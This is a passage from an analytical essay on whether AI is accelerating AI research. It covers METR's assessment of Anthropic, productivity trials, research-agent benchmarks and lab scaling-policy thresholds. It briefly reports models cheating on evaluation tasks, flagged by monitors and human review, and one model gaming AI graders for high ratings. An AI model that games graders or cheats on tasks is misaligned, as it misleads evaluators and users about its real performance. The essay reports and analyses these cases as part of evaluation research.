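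Marcus and others object to the 50% mark because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. In research, it can be the more useful figure if failures are easy to spot and discard. If an engineer can test an agent's code in a minute, an agent that succeeds half the time saves a great deal of labour. An agent that chooses the direction of a month-long training run has to be right much more often.

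Models can also score above their real ability by cheating. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which human reviewers then check and rescore if necessary. Cheating gets harder to detect as tasks become more open-ended and other AI systems do the grading. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. A trend based on such graders' scores could steepen because models had become better at getting high ratings from them.

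### Why a faster curve doesn't identify its cause

Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) suspect in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* that benchmark curves cannot settle whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget". They are right about the curves alone, because companies began using more compute for answering and for reinforcement learning around the time reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes.

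The acceleration that Epoch AI detected began in 2024, before there was good evidence that AI tools made researchers faster, so AI doing AI research is very unlikely to have been the main cause. The same argument doesn't apply to the jump at Mythos in 2026, because by then AI was writing much of the laboratories' code and could have contributed.

A sharper acceleration in the public data would leave the same uncertainty. If the ECI rose by 28 points in 2027 instead of 14, and compute accounted for all of the index's growth, training compute would have to grow 25-fold that year instead of fivefold. No company could sustain that for long, but one might manage it for a single year by moving chips from serving customers to research.

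An observer needs the companies' internal records to distinguish such a surge in compute from AI's own contribution. METR examined some of these records at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation even for those who saw it.

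## What experiments on AI-assisted research show

An experiment can separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster research, because the experimenter decides when people may use AI and keeps the other conditions the same. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

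Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of almost 40%. The programmers described every task before the coin flip, so AI could not appear to save time merely by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

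The slowdown is weak evidence about today's models, and the group was unusual even then. The participants knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before. Their misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it and felt like 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their fourfold uplift by the same factor, the true figure would be 2.7, and the loop strength that Cunningham and colleagues' method derives from it would fall from 0.56 to 0.40. The error could well be different with newer tools, but we can't measure it from a survey alone.

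In August 2025, METR began a larger trial in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both are consistent with no effect.

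METR does not trust these numbers, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, or 31% overall. If the programmer withholds those three tasks, the measured saving would be only 10%.

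METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. Participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI likely helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Such experiments get harder to run as AI improves, because programmers are less willing to give it up for half of their work.

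### Research with a clear score

In other experiments, AI does a piece of AI research without a human user. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing checks for correctness. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, and describes the newer result as superhuman.

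The gain between the two models is impressive, but the human baseline stops at a fourfold improvement, so we can't tell how far a good engineer would get in a month. The size of such a gain also depends on how inefficient the original code was.

METR (2026) used code with much less waste for an experiment published in July. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, in 82 steps. METR started its agents from the 78th record and compared their results with what people would have achieved for the same money.

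The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and an agent make equal progress. METR estimated that each further 1% increase in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. Suppose an agent gains 0.8% with its first $1,000 and then gets stuck. People would need $2,000 for the same gain, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,000. The agent is better value than people only for budgets below that.

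In six runs, METR found horizons between zero and about $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR tested their code again. With budgets of around $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People would have achieved about 4% for the same money. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, but most of them only adjusted settings. The estimate of human costs is rough, since it comes from interviews with two contributors and a language model's judgement. METR expects errors in this estimate to affect the dollar figures more than the ranking of the models.

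Even if an agent beats people with the first $1,000, running it ten times would not give ten times the gain. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them quickly, and a second agent of the same kind finds them bare, while people can still reach the higher ones. Agents like these would give a laboratory a one-time saving on each problem, as expected under the levelling-off reading. A runaway would require each new model to reach higher branches, and to do so quickly enough. METR notes that if agents eventually beat people at every budget, the expenditure horizon would no longer exist. If this were true across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

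Agents have done much better on problems that people had not studied as thoroughly. In an Anthropic project published in April 2026, they studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed all the experiments. The method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, which is a serious weakness if laboratories want to learn about large models from small ones.

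*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested agents on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each behaviour without making the model much less capable. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark withheld from them and on models up to 4.7 times as large. As a baseline, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods, which did less well than the agents' methods. But the researchers had to produce theirs in one shot, which is not how people normally do research. The more interesting result is that agents did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas. This suggests that a lack of good human ideas was not what limited the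 agents, at least on problems with good benchmarks.

*RSIGym* (2026) comes closer to literal self-improvement. Six AI agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each tried to improve a small base model on five benchmarks, and the model's score rose in 29 of the 30 cases. Claude Opus 5 achieved 97% of the available improvement on competition mathematics but only 18% on Terminal-Bench, which tests longer jobs at a computer's command line. Opus 5 also finished ahead of the newer Opus 5.5, but each agent had only one run per benchmark, so the order could be due to luck. The improved model was much weaker than the agents that trained it and could not have taken over their work, so the experiment covers only one round of improvement and doesn't show whether the next would be easier or harder.

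### Can good judgement replace chips?

An AI researcher that learns more from each experiment needs fewer chips, so better judgement could weaken the compute bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgement directly. The tested model designs experiments and interprets their results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out, so a model gets no credit for being a better programmer. The eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist manipulation, each allow 40 hours of computing on a single chip. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

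The main score is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a result that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

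How strongly this suggests acceleration depends on the measure. The quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change of pace. The multiplier can accelerate while quality improves steadily because experts make slow progress towards the end of a task. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of the final score after 10 hours and 100% after 40. A model that ends at 90% after 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that ends at 100% after the same time has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% better result quadruples the multiplier. The compute saving is real, and it is what matters to a laboratory short of chips, but its rapid growth doesn't mean that the models' ideas have improved at the same rate.

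The models also worked under favourable conditions, with a quick and reliable score for every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, this drop is not statistically significant, and the experts might have done worse under those conditions too. To avoid being misled by chance, the best experts measured early on how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

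Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 model submissions, and it found no inventions. Even the best submissions combined or modified published methods. This could mean that progress will slow once the known methods run out. But none of the human submissions contained an invention either. Of these, 72% combined existing methods and only 8% changed one substantially. The tasks may not have required new ideas, in which case they can't show whether models are capable of them.

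Judgement could save even more compute if models could predict an experiment's result before running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier results in the same runs. The best models are about halfway between the accuracy of simply guessing that the score will stay the same and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. Their predictions are useful for discarding bad ideas but far from good enough to replace experiments.

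### Open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing for experiments. One of the researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

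The grades were 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected this. But the agents failed at deciding how to use that engineering work. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but chose a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas would work, and both left more than half of their AI budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the study. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went similarly.

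Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The original authors had spent months on the same questions, and no human team tried to answer them in six days for comparison. But the graders mostly criticized reasoning that more time would not obviously have improved. One agent tested a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its grader called a "huge leap".

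How much this failure matters for self-improvement depends on how much AI progress needs research of this kind. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with engineers making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart. If so, agents that only improve a given score could still produce most of the progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the proportions of incremental work and new ideas at the frontier. Even in incremental work, someone has to choose which score to improve and notice when it stops measuring anything useful.

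### From code to finished software

Studies of ordinary software companies and developers can track AI's gains through to a finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that wanted its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, and AI eventually wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

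The company relieved the pressure by relying less on human review and more on AI review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes were merged at the same rate as others, but this is weak evidence of quality because the checks were changing too. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's automatic tests.

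In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains further, using records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers one year earlier, when the tools were less common. The table gives the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

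| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage, from 17-fold for lines of code to 30% for released software. Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links, the steps that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. In a simplified case with one stage and equal weights, this gives

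output = ((x^−3 + h^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

where x is the amount of code and h is the amount of human work done on it, both relative to their old levels. If x rises to 2.8 and h stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if people also got through their part 1.5 times as fast, output would rise by 80%. Better coding agents would therefore achieve very little by themselves, while modest help with the human part would achieve a lot.

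The study is not a randomised experiment, so people who adopt AI may have been about to become busier anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Counting releases may also understate the gain, since a team that publishes a new version every month can put more into each one. But although the number of new apps rose, their total use in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces examined.

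AI laboratories face similar weak links, but the 30% figure doesn't transfer to them directly. Their engineers write much of their code for one experiment and then discard it, so it never needs a public release. Chips may therefore be the weak link instead of reviewers. Laboratories can also hand reviews to AI, as the company with the overloaded reviewers did, and the gain could be large because so much finished work is waiting for review. The 0.25 describes how developers worked between 2022 and 2026, and it would rise if they found ways to use AI's output with less human attention.

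### From one task to a whole laboratory

Randomized trials show AI's effect on the tasks studied, but we can't add up those effects to find how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory. Suppose ten researchers share enough chips for 100 experiments a week. If one of them gets an AI assistant and runs 20 experiments instead of 10, a trial will record a doubling. If all ten get one, the laboratory can still run only 100 experiments. Trials can also understate AI's effect. METR's programmers chose their tasks in advance, so its trials would miss any project that becomes worth attempting only because AI reduces the work involved.

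An experiment to measure a laboratory's speed would need many comparable laboratories, some with AI and some without, and no frontier company would agree to go without it. METR has considered assigning AI access by person instead of by task, but this needs more participants, and even more of them would refuse to work without AI. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using trials as only one of several measures, along with records of how researchers spend their time.

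Human trials are also slow. METR's second trial started in August 2025 and had produced no reliable estimate by February 2026, and by then programmers had changed how they worked. Its July 2026 test of expenditure horizons did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which were already available. Jaffe and Sherburn could include Opus 5.5 within weeks of its release because they had recorded the human baseline once and could reuse it for every new model. If the compute multiplier they measured keeps doubling every three months, a six-month-old result understates it by a factor of four.

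None of these experiments tested the flagship models of November 2026. A new model can often do what its predecessor could not, but seldom loses an ability altogether. The rejected conference papers are therefore weaker evidence about current agents than the successes on well-scored problems. Only repeating the experiments with newer models would show whether their judgement has improved.

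## What records from inside the laboratories show

The companies' own records are the next best evidence after an experiment on a whole laboratory, because they cover unreleased models and the chips, staff and data used to build them. METR's staff examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their conclusions on 5 November.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the records METR saw, which covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, the efficiency of training methods over time, the volume of code, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's report. The full report ran to about 100 pages.

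### How METR measured the pace

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic can calculate it for models that outsiders have never tested. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which would put the earlier one at about 15. Given that earlier pace, the confidence interval corresponds to 23 to 43 points a year now.

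*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by the reporters Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years between October 2023 and October 2025.

Unreleased models raised the estimate. Anthropic had calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes that model's tests and risks. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

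METR's overall judgement is a doubling compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration and stresses that this guess is very uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. If this is right, the limits most likely to make progress level off soon would not do so in that period. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in the result. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot check which limits METR considered or how close they were.

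### From a steeper line to a cause

METR has to rule out a one-time jump in scores before it can attribute the steeper line to AI. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. A company that gains 13.6 points in a year and also makes one jump of 5.8 points gains 19.4 in total, or 1.4 times the usual amount, even if its pace is the same before and after the jump.

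*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, cites leaked information to support an explanation that Todd also considered, that the model was unusually large. Scores kept rising quickly with the later, unreleased models, which is evidence that the progress was more than a single jump.

A jump could still account for part of the change. dprkay found that the scores fit well if Anthropic made a jump with Mythos and then improved at 1.63 times its earlier pace, which would make the lasting change noticeably smaller than 1.9. This alternative is plausible, although the fit is based on few models and on a guess that Model 4 is as large as Mythos.

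The result also depends on Anthropic's growth rate before October 2025, which METR acknowledges may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, the recent 29 points would be a 1.6-fold increase. The industry grew 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't exceptionally slow, though the two indices aren't strictly comparable.

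Even a real change in the index may not reflect an equal change in ability. AECI consists largely of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and companies train their models on such tasks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic may also work harder at the benchmarks it uses internally. The index could also understate progress. METR observes, in a summary that uncutnews.ch published in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the world. METR adds that some of Anthropic's growth rates have recently increased further, which a single line through the whole year would understate.

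The last step is to conclude, partly by elimination, that AI caused the acceleration. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. Some other input would have had to grow enormously to overcome both. Training compute had not grown faster than before, while the amount of work that AI did had grown enormously. This reasoning depends on ruling out other causes, and a new training method, better data or more chips for experiments could each have contributed. METR had data on several of these, but the public report doesn't show how much each of them changed.

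Attribution is harder because the causes of the acceleration may have changed over time. METR thinks other causes played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI is responsible for most of the faster pace today. Suppose a new training method doubled Anthropic's pace in November 2025 and its benefits faded over the next ten months, while AI's help grew just fast enough to replace them. The scores would follow a single straight line all year, and the chart would not show that the cause had changed. METR therefore needed other evidence, such as interviews and internal data.

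AI's share of the acceleration matters nearly as much as the size of the acceleration. The table shows how many times faster Anthropic would be progressing with AI than without it, assuming the other causes would have had the same effect without AI.

| Anthropic's pace compared with before | If AI caused half of the increase | If AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.13 | 1.23 |
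| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 times | 1.50 | 2.14 |

Based on METR's central figures, AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The values METR considers possible range from a barely noticeable speedup to more than a doubling.

### How far to trust a redacted report

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to remove what it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

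Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published index. That may be so, but METR's own staff still disagree about what the evidence means, so readers might not find the redacted pages convincing.

METR's independence counts in its favour. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration before they changed their minds. That makes them less likely to have looked only for evidence of one.

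Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was about to sell shares. It chose which evidence METR and the public would see, though it could not choose METR's conclusions. A second outside team with the same access would be the best check on both.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied on the day METR's report appeared. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also cited METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. He defended the redactions, saying that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. If he is right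 about the second reason, Anthropic has found methods that others could copy, and publishing the evidence that AI is speeding up its research would help them do the same.

### What a doubled pace requires of researchers

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more.

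Overall capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, the methods must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. If the methods used to account for two-thirds of progress instead of half, they would have to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

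Better methods require both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows as before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' work, so making discovery two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace after several months. Cotra arrives at an increase of about tenfold, meaning that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

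The second step depends heavily on the share of research input assigned to researchers' work. If that share were a third instead of half, tripling the rate of discovery would take 27 times as much work. It is hard to believe that AI that mainly assists people could provide such a large increase. The more work the calculation requires, the more likely it is that something else, such as additional chips for experiments, explains part of Anthropic's progress.

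Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Their estimates have risen steeply within a year. The first figure in the table comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which wunan and others discussed on LessWrong, and the last two come from The Indian Express.

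| Model that staff were using | Self-reported uplift |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5, mid-2026 | About 6 |
| Best unreleased model, October 2026 | About 12 |

METR considers the October polls very weak evidence. Employees answered without much thought, and an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's. The threefold rise since the spring is also uncertain. It would be real if employees exaggerated by the same factor every time, but the surveys differed in their methods and participants.

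Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a useful way to make such answers precise. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI at all if each technical employee could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's author considered a gain of that size very unlikely with Mythos Preview. Anyone who agrees and also accepts METR's attribution has to believe that AI's help grew severalfold in about half a year.

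### What eight times as much code implies

Before METR's assessment, the best-known internal figures were about code. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software, and that in the second quarter each engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. The company also said it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

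Thomas Kwa (2026) infers from this eightfold figure that researchers are more than twice as productive. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and gets the same result from every standard economic model he considered. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

A reconstruction of the argument explains the "more than twice". Suppose a researcher used to split their time evenly between writing code and other work, such as reading results and planning experiments. AI makes coding faster, and the researcher then divides their time to produce the most research. This division depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work.

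At an elasticity of 1, the best division is still half and half. Eight times as much code then means coding is eight times as fast, and research output rises by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight. The next table gives the results for other elasticities, all with eight times as much code.

| Elasticity between code and other work | How much faster coding must be | Research output |
|---|---|---|
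| Close to 0 | Enormously | Just above 2 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 4 times | 4 |

The result never falls to 2 because people write far more code than they need only when writing it takes almost no time. That leaves nearly the whole day for their other work, twice as much as before. If researchers had to do coding and other work in fixed proportions, they could at most double both, so an eightfold increase in code would be impossible, as a reader of Kwa's note also observed.

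The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If coding used to take a quarter of the researcher's time, an elasticity of 1 gives 1.7 instead of 2.8, and the minimum falls to 1.3. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the 2.8 falls to 2. Another reader suggested that developers might now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as they used to. Much of the additional code would then go into ideas that they would have rejected after careful thought, so the volume of code would be a poor guide to research.

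Cotra's steps can also be applied in reverse, starting from the figure of 2.8. If researchers' work counts for half of the research input, methods improve 1.7 times as fast. If methods in turn account for half of overall progress, the company's overall progress speeds up by about a third. An eightfold increase in code in the spring is therefore consistent with a much smaller acceleration than the doubling METR reported for October.

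Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and that the company published them days after it filed to sell shares. The figures also include a measure that is closer to research than lines of code are. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. The rise shows how much Claude improved only if the tasks were comparable throughout.

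In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a change in how they score the work could look like a change in the work itself. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If 26% of working time were eliminated and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from Claude's help with work that people lead. This fits with what Anthropic's staff told METR, which is that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. The staff also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

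### Anthropic's estimates and its threshold

Anthropic's published estimates rose quickly in 2026, and METR twice criticised them as too reassuring or too poorly supported. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on the risks of automated research in Anthropic's February report and did not think the evidence adequately supported its conclusion. METR said that the staff survey had too few participants and asked questions that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had also relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests of research ability.

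In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were reaching their maximum scores. METR read the public and private versions of the report during its assessment and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and it later gave a figure of 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5.

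Each estimate included more of the recent models, and each additional model after a change of slope makes the new slope easier to see, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't mean that the pace itself jumped within weeks. For the same reason, an estimate made soon after a change will usually understate it, whether or not the company wants to reassure people.

The figures matter because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs.

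In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra believes, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic had already crossed it. Her reading is reasonable because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and the attribution only has to be plausible.

Anthropic also has some room to disagree because of the policy's wording. METR compared the recent pace with a 19-month average, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher. METR's best estimate from the index is also 1.9, not 2, although the difference means little given the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace, including where the company stands against its policy.

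A runaway would require the pace of progress to keep rising as each new model helped build the next, so crossing the threshold would not show that one had begun. METR considers a runaway a significant risk because it found no strong diminishing returns, but a single year of faster progress is too short to show that the pace will keep rising.

### OpenAI's records

METR assessed only Anthropic, so the evidence about OpenAI comes mainly from OpenAI itself. The company's claim to have built an "automated research intern" concerns the tasks its agents can do under supervision, not how much faster its models improve. Its figures on real research tasks are more useful, and they show that agents completed twice as large a share of two- to four-hour tasks in October as in March. Ramez Naam, who judges agents by the tasks they complete 80% of the time, reads OpenAI's record as flat. That standard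 suits work that nobody checks, but for supervised research the increase is a real gain.

That gain roughly limits how much handing over whole tasks could speed up research. If all of OpenAI's research consisted of two- to four-hour tasks, and agents did their share instantly and their failures took up no one's time, research would have gone 1.3 times as fast in March and almost 1.9 times as fast in October. With four- to eight-hour tasks, the figures are 1.15 and 1.5. Time spent on checking and failed attempts would lower these figures, while AI's help with the tasks people still do would raise them. The number of experiments per researcher rose by a similar amount, 1.6-fold, but that may cover a different period.

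In November, InfoCity reported that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for AI self-improvement. That rating also describes how useful the model is to researchers. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines "high" as an improvement on 2024 equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, "critical", requires either an AI research scientist better than any person or progress, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

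If those definitions still applied in November, a model could earn the "high" rating even if the company progressed no faster than before, because the supply of chips for experiments might limit what the additional engineers could achieve. A company that had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but still be far from the fivefold pace that OpenAI calls critical.

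## What shows up in science and the economy

If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI, the effects should also show up elsewhere, in records of security flaws, theorems, profits and jobs. These records provide a separate test because most of the people who keep them have no stake in how a model scores. But the absence of an effect is weak evidence against a speed-up, since effects take time to appear. Suppose a new model can do half of an insurer's claims work. The insurer might need a year to test it and another to reorganise its staff, and the gain would reach official statistics some months later, when several newer models would already be out.

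### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

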